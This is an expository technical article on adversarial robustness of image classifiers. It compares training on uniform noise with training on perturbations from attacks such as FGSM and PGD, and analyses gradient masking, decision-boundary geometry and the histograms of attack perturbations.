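# Uniform noise and attack-derived distributions as sources of perturbations for training image classifiers

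## Perturbations, attacks and two ways of training against them

An image classifier is a function, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Very small changes to the pixel values can make an otherwise accurate classifier return a wrong label, even when a person cannot tell the changed image from the original. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example and the array of changes a perturbation, written δ. One family of remedies trains the classifier on slightly perturbed copies of its images, with the original labels. The perturbations can come from a random number generator, which takes almost no computation, or from an attack on the classifier, which is slow. A third, intermediate option is to draw them at random from a distribution that imitates what the attack would produce.

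### The classifier, its loss and the epsilon ball

The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files store these as integers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255, so an image x is a point in [0, 1]³⁰⁷². A network with weights θ computes a score from x for each class, called the logit zᵢ. The softmax function turns the ten logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. If the correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y. The loss is about 0.01 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and about 5 when that probability is 0.0067.

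Ordinary training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, while attacks use the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. This gradient consists of 3,072 numbers, each the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. Backpropagation, also used in ordinary training, computes ∇ₓL in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The size of a perturbation δ is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), is Euclidean length. The epsilon ball is the set of perturbations whose norm is at most ε. In the ℓ∞ norm it is a box. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal et al., 2021) uses the customary CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2. The ℓ∞ limit allows every pixel value to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range.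 The two balls are very different sets, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and ε. Changing all 3072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of roughly 0.50. Conversely, the ℓ2 ball allows a single value to change by half its range, far more than the ℓ∞ limit allows.

### How FGSM and PGD compute a perturbation

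Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL. For small δ the loss is close to a linear function, L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ. Inside the box each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the sum is largest when every δᵢ sits at the end of its range that has the sign of gᵢ. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

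δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. The last step clips x + δ to valid pixel values, so a red value of 250/255 can rise by only 5/255, even if ε is larger. For logistic regression, which is linear before its final function, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the box exactly. In a deep network, the gradient changes within the box, so a single step may find a perturbation that is only moderately harmful.

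Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it begins at a random start δ⁰, commonly a uniform draw from the box, and then repeats

δᵗ⁺¹ = Π( δᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which maps the result to the nearest allowed perturbation. For the box, the projection clips each entry of δ to [−ε, ε], then clips x + δ to [0, 1]. For an ℓ2 ball, the step usually follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

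For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2/255 at ε = 8/255. A pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign can move 14/255, enough to reach the face of the box unless it started within 2/255 of the opposite face. If the sign changes, the value can stop almost anywhere. Implementations also differ in where the attack starts. In *Torchattacks*, a software library of attacks, Kim (2020) lists an iterative attack that starts at the unchanged image, PGD with a uniform start, and a third version that starts from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. These choices affect the resulting perturbations, which matters to anyone who wants to imitate them.

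PGD can find different perturbations for the same image, depending on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues restarted it up to 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses were nearly equal, but the end points lay far apart, with angles close to 90° between them. An attack with a random start thus already defines a probability distribution over perturbations for each image.

A white-box attack has full access to the classifier, including the weights it needs to compute gradients. Black-box attacks work without the target's weights; one kind, the transfer attack, computes perturbations on a different classifier and applies them to the target. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks intended as a minimum test for new defences. The set contains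 two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack at a stated ε. Since an attack may miss a harmful perturbation, this figure is only an upper bound on the share of images that are safe from every perturbation of size up to ε. The bound can be loose. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The 2017 CIFAR-10 classifier from Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) measured about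 71% for a recent large network under a stronger attack.

### The average and the maximum

Augmented training draws each perturbation from a sampling distribution q and lowers the average loss:

minimise over θ:  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ E_{δ∼q} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training aims at the worst case in the epsilon ball:

minimise over θ:  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Both objectives take the same outer average over images and labels. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes the difference as one between an adversary that searches the whole set for the worst perturbation and a "lazy" adversary that fixes a probability measure over the set. *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (2021) uses a pure case of the sampled objective. It draws perturbations from a chosen distribution before training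 starts, and they depend on neither the classifier nor any attack.

Adversarial training approximates the maximum, which no one computes exactly for a deep network, by attacking each batch of images with PGD. It then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. With seven PGD steps, each update needs seven extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as it does with random noise. Avoiding this extra computation is the main attraction of sampling.

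If q stays inside the ball, the maximum loss over the ball is at least as large as the average loss under q. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training therefore also minimises an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform noise. But a low average loss under uniform noise does not guarantee a low maximum. Suppose the perturbation is a single number between −ε and ε, and the loss is 5 on a stretch covering 1% of the interval and 0.01 everywhere else. The average loss under uniform sampling is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 5 ≈ 0.06, while the maximum is 5.

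Adding dimensions makes the gap between average and worst-case loss much larger. Suppose the loss is 5 when 20 particular pixel values all lie in the upper half of their allowed range, and 0.01 otherwise. A uniform draw meets that condition with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so the average loss is 0.010005. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If every one of them had such a peak, 100 passes through the data with a fresh draw each time would make 5 million draws, of which about five would hit a peak. Training could therefore reach a very low average loss and leave nearly every peak in place. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses a similar example, in which the decision boundary cuts a small cap off a sphere around the image. A random point on the sphere seldom falls in the cap, however near the cap is. In real networks, the size of the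 gap depends on how the noise aligns with the gradient.

The average also depends on q. If half the draws from q fell on the peak, the average loss would be about 2.5, and training would strongly favor removing the peak. If all the draws fell at the maximum, the two objectives would be the same. Such a q is hard to choose because the peak's position depends on the image and on the weights, which change with every update.

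### Gradient masking

The toy loss is flat away from its peak, so the gradient there is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Unless the random start happened to fall on the peak, the attack would fail and the classifier would look robust. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a classifier's gradients mislead attacks and make the classifier seem more robust than it is.

Gradients can vanish because of arithmetic alone. The image gradient of the cross-entropy is (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ. When p_y is very close to 1, all the coefficients are close to zero, and finite-precision arithmetic may round the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying every logit by a large constant has this effect without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients had vanished at almost every pixel value, and dividing the logits by a constant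 was enough to make PGD work far better against it.

Training on attacks can also produce masking, which matters for any plan to imitate them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied a large network trained against a one-step attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Such training can reach a low loss by making the network robust, or by making its loss surface so curved near the images that a single gradient step no longer finds anything harmful. The second happened here, as shown by the error rates, which were 26.6% under the white-box one-step attack and 36.3% under the same kind of attack computed on an undefended network and transferred. The average cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one.

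In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found gradient masking in seven of nine defences from a single conference, broke six of the seven completely, and listed five signs of masking. The two most useful signs are that a stronger attack succeeds less often than a weaker one, and that a transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. The table lists all five alongside the checks that *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports for a classifier that shows none of the signs.

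| Sign of masking | Accuracy of a classifier without the sign |
|---|---|
| One-step attack beats iterative attack | 76.31% under 1 step of PGD, 43.65% under 20 steps |
| Transfer attack beats white-box attack | 59.17% under transfer, 43.65% under white-box |
| Attack with no effective limit on size still fails on some images | 0% at ε = 255/255 |
| Random draws find errors where gradient attacks find none | No errors in 100 draws per image |
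| A larger ε does not help the attack | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at ε = 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

The fourth check is weak, since Athalye and colleagues had in mind 100,000 draws or more. Passing all five also proves less than people often assume. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. At ε = 4/255, on 100 ImageNet classes, one version of it raised accuracy under 10-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the internal noise before each step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without the defence. For any training method that involves noise, a gain under plain PGD is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested the method with stronger attacks.

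### Where the perturbations should come from

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) list three choices that anyone who trains on perturbed copies has to make: the size ε, the norm, and the sampling method, such as random sampling or adversarial attacks. An early comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests how much the sampling method can matter. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on FGSM. After training on uniform noise, it misclassified 90.4%. With noise that moves each pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε at random, the same two values that FGSM uses, the error was 86.2%.

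That last figure is slightly better than the one for uniform noise but far short of the one for FGSM. However, random signs are about the crudest possible imitation of an attack, and the test covered only one small dataset and one attack. A better imitation could copy more of what an attack does, including its dependence on the image and the current weights. Does it help to sample training perturbations as an attack would produce them?

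## Why uniform noise rarely raises the loss as an attack does

In the MNIST test by Goodfellow and colleagues, the uniform noise and the FGSM perturbations had the same limit on how much each pixel could change, yet training on the noise left the network as vulnerable to FGSM as before. Both kinds of perturbation change pixel values by similar amounts, but they differ in how well those changes align with the gradient of the loss. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, such as one from CIFAR-10, a random perturbation hardly aligns with the gradient at all.

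### The first-order change in loss

To first order, as in the derivation of FGSM, a perturbation changes the loss of an image with gradient g by

ΔL ≈ g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

FGSM turns every term into ε|gᵢ|, so the sum is ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ = Σᵢ |gᵢ| adds up the absolute values.

Uniform noise draws each δᵢ independently from [−ε, ε], without regard to gᵢ. Each term gᵢδᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum averages zero. A uniform draw from [−ε, ε] has variance ε²/3, and the variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance (ε²/3) Σᵢ gᵢ² and standard deviation ε‖g‖₂/√3. FGSM's effect, ε‖g‖₁, is √3 · ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ times this standard deviation.

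If the entries of g look like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, their average absolute value is about s√(2/π), or 0.80s. With n entries, ‖g‖₁ is then about 0.80sn and ‖g‖₂ is about s√n, so their ratio is about √(2n/π). For n = 3,072, the ratio is about 44, and FGSM's effect is about 77 times the standard deviation of the noise's effect.

Drawing more noise samples is not a practical way to close a gap of that size. The effect of the noise is a sum of thousands of small independent terms, so it closely follows a normal distribution. Even a tenth of FGSM's effect is 7.7 standard deviations, which noise reaches about once in 10¹⁴ draws. Training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 makes 5 million draws, and the largest effect among them should be near 5 standard deviations, about 7% of what FGSM achieves every time.

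Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, so the correct logit leads the other by ln 99 ≈ 4.6 and the loss is 0.01. Suppose also that the lead is linear in the pixel values and that FGSM reduces it to exactly zero. The probability then falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. Uniform noise from the same box shifts the lead by only about 4.6/77 = 0.06 in either direction, so the probability typically stays between 0.989 and 0.991. The average loss under noise exceeds the clean loss by about 0.00002, which leaves augmented training almost nothing to correct, even though the box contains a perturbation that brings the two classes to a tie.

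Averaging over uniform noise removes the first-order change in the loss and leaves a second-order term, (ε²/6) times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each pixel value. Adversarial training, to first order, minimizes L + ε‖g‖₁, which directly penalizes the gradient g. Training on uniform noise affects the gradient only indirectly, through the much smaller second-order term.

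### Length and direction

The inner product also equals ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos φ, where φ is the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, and cos φ is the alignment. This splits the factor of 77 into a part due to the perturbation's length and a part due to its direction.

At ε = 8/255, uniform noise has an ℓ2 length of about ε√(n/3) = 32ε ≈ 1.00, with a standard deviation of about 0.008 across draws, while an FGSM perturbation has a length of 1.74. The noise's alignment with g averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n ≈ 0.018, while FGSM's alignment is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 for the Gaussian-like gradient.

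| At ε = 8/255, n = 3,072 | Uniform noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 length | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Alignment with the gradient | about 0.018, either sign | 0.80 |
| First-order change in loss, as a multiple of ‖g‖₂ | about 0.018, either sign | 1.39 |

Uniform noise affects the loss less than an FGSM perturbation does, by a factor of 1.7 because it is shorter and a further factor of 44 because of its direction. If the noise were scaled up to the same length, its effect would still be 44 times smaller. The same is true of noise that moves each value by exactly +ε or −ε at random.

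### How evenly the gradient is spread

These figures assume that the loss is roughly linear across the box, that the noise is independent from one pixel value to the next, and that clipping to valid pixel values has little effect. They also assume a Gaussian-like gradient, which is the assumption most worth checking because FGSM's advantage depends on it.

The noise's typical alignment is 0.018 for any gradient. FGSM's alignment is ‖g‖₁/(√n‖g‖₂), which falls as the gradient becomes more uneven. If k entries of g have the same size and the rest are zero, FGSM's alignment is √(k/n) and its effect is √(3k) times the standard deviation of the noise's effect. This ratio is 96 when all 3,072 entries are equal in size, 9.5 when 30 are non-zero, and 1.7 when only one is. In the last case, one noise draw in 20 achieves at least 90% of FGSM's effect. Uniform noise would therefore be a fair substitute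 for an attack on a classifier whose loss depended on one or two pixel values.

Real gradients have a lower ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 norm than random vectors do. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained 45 small networks, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and attacked them by moving each image along its raw gradient until the label changed. Each perturbation is proportional to g, so it has the same ratio of norms as the gradient. Across the class pairs, the average norms they report give ratios of about 31 to 35, against 44 for their random perturbations. With these lower ratios, FGSM's expected effect falls from 77 standard deviations to between 54 and 61, and its alignment falls from 0.80 to about 0.6.

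A perturbation spread evenly over about 1,100 of the 3,072 values would also have a ratio of 33, so these attacks are less localised than Sutton and colleagues suggest. They call the attacks very localised because the largest change to a single value is far above the average change. The gradients of these networks are more uneven than Gaussian draws, but still far too spread out for noise to follow them by chance.

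The linearity assumption is less reliable because the loss of a deep network can curve within the box. FGSM may then raise the loss by less than ε‖g‖₁, and PGD may find a different, more harmful direction. The noise may also have a larger average effect than in the two-class example, but it is still sampled without any information about which directions are harmful.

### Noise from a box and noise from a ball

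Much of the theory concerns a different kind of uniform noise, drawn from an ℓ2 ball or its surface. In high dimensions these two are nearly the same. When n = 3,072, only 0.99³⁰⁷² ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of a ball of radius r lies within 0.99r of its center, so practically every draw from the ball has a length close to r.

To first order, the worst perturbation in the ball points along the gradient and raises the loss by r‖g‖₂. Noise from the ball changes the loss by about r‖g‖₂/√n. The ratio is √n ≈ 55 however evenly the gradient is spread across coordinates, whereas for the box it ranges from 1.7 to 96.

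If ε stays fixed while images gain pixels, the length of noise from the ℓ∞ box grows in proportion to √n, but the length of noise from an ℓ2 ball of fixed radius does not. Sutton and colleagues give this caution about their own theorems. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits, noise from the ℓ2 ball has a length of 0.50, half that of noise from the ℓ∞ box. When the lengths match, the two kinds of noise have much the same effect for any gradient that is spread over many values. A result about a ball of radius 1.00 therefore applies approximately to uniform noise at ε = 8/255.

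### Distance to the decision boundary

A rise in the loss matters mainly when it changes the predicted label. If an image lies at a distance a from a flat decision boundary, a perturbation changes the label if it moves the image towards the boundary by at least a. An attack can point entirely in that direction, while noise of length ℓ in n dimensions moves the image only about ℓ/√n along it. Uniform noise at ε = 8/255 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image 0.018 towards or away from the boundary, though its total length is 1.00.

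*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* proves this for linear classifiers with two classes. It compares the average distance to the boundary with the average radius at which random noise, uniform on a sphere around the image, changes the label with some small probability q. If an image with n input dimensions is at distance a from the boundary, then at most a fraction 2 exp(−a²n/(2ℓ²)) of a sphere of radius ℓ around it lies beyond the boundary. Setting this bound equal to q gives a radius of at least a√n/√(2 ln(2/q)), so the noise has to be longer than the worst-case perturbation by a factor proportional to √n. A matching upper bound holds for q below 1/12. For q = 1% and n = 3,072, the noise has to be between 17 and 38 times as long as the worst-case perturbation.

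The same work measured both quantities for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on images scaled to unit length. For a linear classifier on the digits 4 and 5 from MNIST, the average worst-case distance was 0.08, and random noise reached a 1% error rate at a radius of 0.97. For aeroplanes against automobiles from CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.04 and the radius 0.94. The ratios are about 12 and 24. For a flat boundary, the expected ratio is √n/2.33, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean. This formula also gives 12 for MNIST's 784 pixels and 24 for CIFAR-10. Classifiers with quadratic and cubic boundaries had similar ratios, 10 to 11 on the digits and 22 to 24 on the photographs.

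In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the √n result to the curved boundaries of neural networks, provided the boundary bends little. They measure bending by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side without crossing it. For noise in a single random direction, their theorem requires the ball's radius to be at least 5n times the image's distance from the boundary, or more than 15,000 times for CIFAR-10. This condition is demanding, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, and they report that their estimates were accurate for the deep networks they tested.

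Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. The shortest harmful perturbation in the subspace is longer than the unrestricted one by a factor of about √(n/m). When m is 1% of n, or about 31 directions for CIFAR-10, the factor is only 10. The best direction in such a subspace has an alignment of about 0.1 with the gradient, compared with 0.018 for a single random direction. Even a little information about the harmful direction can therefore help considerably, which gives some reason to try sampling distributions that only partly imitate an attack.

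### How a classifier can be stable under noise and open to attack

Sutton and colleagues ask how almost every image can lie close to the boundary while random noise almost never reveals it. Their simplest result concerns one image at distance a from a flat boundary, with noise uniform in an ℓ2 ball of radius r ≥ a. The probability that a draw changes the label is at most

½ (1 − a²/r²)^(n/2)

which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

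They then model the data as two classes, each filling a ball of radius 1. The centres are 2a apart, and the boundary is the plane halfway between them. Although the balls overlap heavily if a is small, nearly all of a ball's volume in high dimensions lies close to any plane through its centre. For n = 3,072, a random point is typically about 0.018 from such a plane, so nearly every image is on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance close to a.

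When a = 0.1 and the data are spread uniformly over the balls, the bounds give an error rate of at most about one in ten million without noise. For all but about one image in ten million, some perturbation of length 0.2 changes the label. Yet random noise from a ball of that radius changes the label with a probability of at most about one in 44,000.

The model requires the assumption that the data spread through all 3,072 dimensions without concentrating anywhere, which is hard to defend for photographs. A more general version drops this assumption and lets the boundary be a plane with bends of limited steepness, but its bounds then depend on how the data lie around the plane.

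The gap between the classes is also essential. Sutton and colleagues replace the balls with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. Typical images now lie within about 1/√n of the boundary, which is also how far noise of length 1 moves them towards it. Their lower bound on the probability that this noise changes the label stays at about 12% however large n becomes. Noise of length ℓ can therefore cross a boundary about ℓ/√n away, but it misses one several times farther away, even when an attack could reach that boundary with a small fraction of the noise's length.

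Experiments agree with the theory in direction but not in magnitude. For each correctly classified CIFAR-10 image whose classification their attack could change, Sutton and colleagues drew 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the attack's length. The table compares the flat-boundary bound for one draw with the median share, over nine class pairs, of these test images whose classification changed under at least one of the 2,000 draws.

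| Noise radius ÷ attack length | Bound for one draw | Images changed by any of 2,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.57% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 40.57% |

Noise twice as long as the attack almost never changed the label, but noise ten times as long changed it far more often than the bound allows. This is probably because the attack computes a single gradient and searches along a straight line, so it can overestimate the distance to the boundary. For one cat image, the attack needed a length of 1.94, and noise of length 19.4 changed the label in 83 of 2,000 draws. A flat boundary would have to lie only 0.61 from the image to produce that error rate. Bends in the boundary could also explain the mismatch, especially with noise this large.

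### Does error under noise predict nearby adversarial examples?

The cat calculation derives a distance from an error rate under noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this relationship to argue that errors under random noise and nearby adversarial examples belong to the same set of errors, so reducing one should reduce the other. Their argument might seem to support training on noise.

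They use Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. For a flat boundary, if a share μ of noisy copies is misclassified, the nearest error lies at a distance of

a = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.23. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but it sets the length of the noise, which is σ√n. In three dimensions the noise has a length of 0.17, and in CIFAR-10's 3,072 it has a length of 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A 1% error rate under heavy noise is thus enough to explain an adversarial example that a person can hardly see.

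Ford and colleagues tested the formula on test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For ordinary networks and networks trained on Gaussian noise, most images fell near the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicted.

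They also give a result that doesn't assume a flat boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of noisy copies is misclassified, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for any classifier, but it concerns distances from the noisy copies. Extending it to the clean image still requires something like the flat-boundary assumption.

Although frequent errors under noise imply that errors are near, the inequality does not show that errors are far away when they are rare under noise. A flat boundary is the best case, and an error region made of thin slivers can pass close to every image while having a tiny probability under the noise.

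Comparisons between training methods support a real but loose link between a network's tolerance of noise and the distance from an image to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise each increased both, but Gaussian noise improved tolerance more and adversarial training increased the distance more. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network classified 62.8% correctly under speckle noise, compared with 81.8% for an adversarially trained network and 91.1% for one trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1.

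The link between robustness to attacks and robustness to noise does not hold on MNIST. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues' explanation is that the digits let the network learn to threshold pixel values, which removes small changes to nearly black or nearly white pixels.

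The argument suggests a check for gradient masking that takes little compute: measure accuracy under random noise, which can be sampled without gradients and so is unaffected by masking. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that appeared robust because of vanishing gradients, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

### What the link implies for training on noise

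The link is consistent with the first-order calculation, since both follow from the same geometry, but it shows how strong the noise would have to be. For a flat boundary, uniform noise at ε = 8/255 acts like Gaussian noise with σ = ε/√3 ≈ 0.018. An image whose nearest error lies at the customary ℓ2 limit of 0.50 would then have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸ under the noise. Training for 100 epochs draws 100 noisy copies of each image. If the network classifies all 100 correctly, the error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence, which puts the boundary at least 0.034 away, about 7% of the required distance. Performance under noise this weak does not distinguish a robust network from a fragile one, so training with it does little to favor the robust one.

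Stronger noise can make them distinguishable, but networks classify poorly under it. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on Gaussian noise at several strengths and tested each network at the strength used to train it. The table compares the networks' error rates with the rate that a flat boundary at distance 0.50 would produce.

| σ | Typical noise length | Error rate for a boundary at 0.50 | Measured test error |
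|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.4 | 10⁻⁸⁹ | 5.2% |
| 0.075 | 4.2 | 10⁻¹¹ | 9.6% |
| 0.15 | 8.3 | 0.04% | 22.5% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 2.3% | 37.8% |

At σ = 0.25, training could detect and reduce an error rate of 2.3%, and the network reached 99.4% accuracy under noise on the training images. On test images, it reached only 62.2%. The obstacle at this strength is that what the network learns from noisy training images does not carry over to new ones, whereas at lower strengths it was that noise misses the harmful directions.

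The measured error rates are averages that include images the network would get wrong without noise, so a few hard images could account for most of the errors. Ford and colleagues checked this for a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1 and found that about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. By their formula, each of those images has a misclassified point within an ℓ2 distance of 0.31, inside the limit of 0.50, even though the network had trained on noise more than five times as strong as uniform noise at ε = 8/255.

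## The shapes of perturbation histograms

Uniform noise is sampled without using the gradient, so it almost never points in a harmful direction. Sampling from a distribution copied from an attack might work better. The easiest property to copy is how far the attack moves each pixel value, which is all a perturbation histogram records.

A perturbation histogram shows how often each difference occurs after running an attack on a set of images and subtracting each original from its perturbed copy. A thousand CIFAR-10 images give about 3 million differences. The histogram doesn't record which image, position or colour channel each difference came from, so it reduces a set of 3,072-dimensional perturbations to a one-dimensional distribution.

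Some histograms show signed differences and others show only their size, which hides any imbalance between brightening and darkening. Saving the perturbed images as ordinary files rounds every difference to a multiple of 1/255, so only 17 values can occur at ε = 8/255. After rounding, uniform noise has 1/16 of its values in each of the 15 inner bins but only 1/32 in the bin at each bound, which is half as wide.

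### Uniform noise and FGSM

Uniform noise has a histogram that is flat from −ε to ε and zero outside that range, and its root mean square is ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. In the ideal case, the histogram of an FGSM perturbation consists of two spikes, at −ε and ε, and the root mean square is ε. The spikes are equally high if positive and negative gradients are equally common.

Real FGSM histograms can have a third spike at zero, between the two at the positive and negative bounds, because the sign function returns zero where the gradient is exactly zero and those pixel values don't change. This spike can be large on a network with vanishing gradients. Clipping to the valid pixel range also leaves some perturbations smaller than the bound.

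### How PGD's settings shape the interior

Suppose PGD starts at the unchanged image, with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. Each step moves a pixel value up or down by 2/255 unless the projection stops it at the bound. Apart from the effects of clipping to the valid range, every difference from the original image is therefore an even multiple of 1/255, and the histogram is empty at odd multiples. After seven steps, the difference also can't be zero for a pixel value whose gradient never vanishes. An odd number of ±2/255 steps can't sum to zero, and a value that loses a step at the bound has too few steps left to return to where it started.

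A uniform random start fills the gaps, because a value that starts at 0.7/255 moves to 2.7/255, then 4.7/255. Once a value has reached the bound, its starting point no longer matters, and later steps back from the bound land on exactly 6/255 or 4/255. The histogram therefore has a smooth background from values that never reached the bound, a large spike at each bound, and smaller spikes at even multiples of 1/255. The Gaussian start in one version of PGD in Kim's library should blur the even multiples only slightly, because its standard deviation of 0.001 is about a quarter of 1/255.

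The share of perturbation values at the bounds depends on how consistently the gradient keeps its sign. If the sign never changes, four steps take every value from zero to a bound. If the sign were equally likely to be positive or negative at each step, only 11% of values would be at the bounds after seven steps. With more steps, the share would level off at 22%, because the values would become evenly spread over nine possible values, two of which are the bounds. If each pixel value had a preferred sign that came up 90% of the time, the long-run share would be 89%, and with a preference of 70% it would be 57%.

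The steps also have to be large enough for values to reach the bounds. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that PGD with some standard step sizes did not reach the limit, so the effective ε was well below the stated one. It derives step sizes proportional to ε/√T for T steps, as one would expect if the steps partly cancel. A step of ε/T would bring a value from zero to the bound only if its gradient never changed sign. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of 0.25ε from a uniform start. The total path is 5ε, more than twice the width of the box, so a value can reach a bound even if its gradient changes sign several times.

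### One gradient step from a random start

For one attack, RS-FGSM, the histogram can be derived exactly under a simple assumption. RS-FGSM draws each component of a starting perturbation η uniformly from [−ε, ε], takes one step of α = 1.25ε along the sign of the gradient at x + η, and clips the resulting perturbation back to [−ε, ε]. The assumption is that the gradient's sign at each pixel value is independent of η. The derivation also ignores clipping to the valid pixel range.

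For a pixel value with a positive gradient, η + 1.25ε is uniform between 0.25ε and 2.25ε before clipping. It is at least ε whenever η is at least −0.25ε, which covers 1.25ε of an interval 2ε wide, or 62.5%. Clipping sets all of these values to exactly ε. The other 37.5% are spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε. A negative gradient gives the mirror image, so the full histogram has a spike at each bound, a low plateau between each spike and ±0.25ε, and no values between −0.25ε and 0.25ε.

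The mean square combines the two parts:

0.625ε² + ∫ z²/(2ε) dz from 0.25ε to ε = (0.625 + 0.164)ε² = (101/128)ε²

The root mean square is 0.89ε. This agrees with the attack's expected squared length: *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) gives it as (101/128)nε², where n is the number of pixel values.

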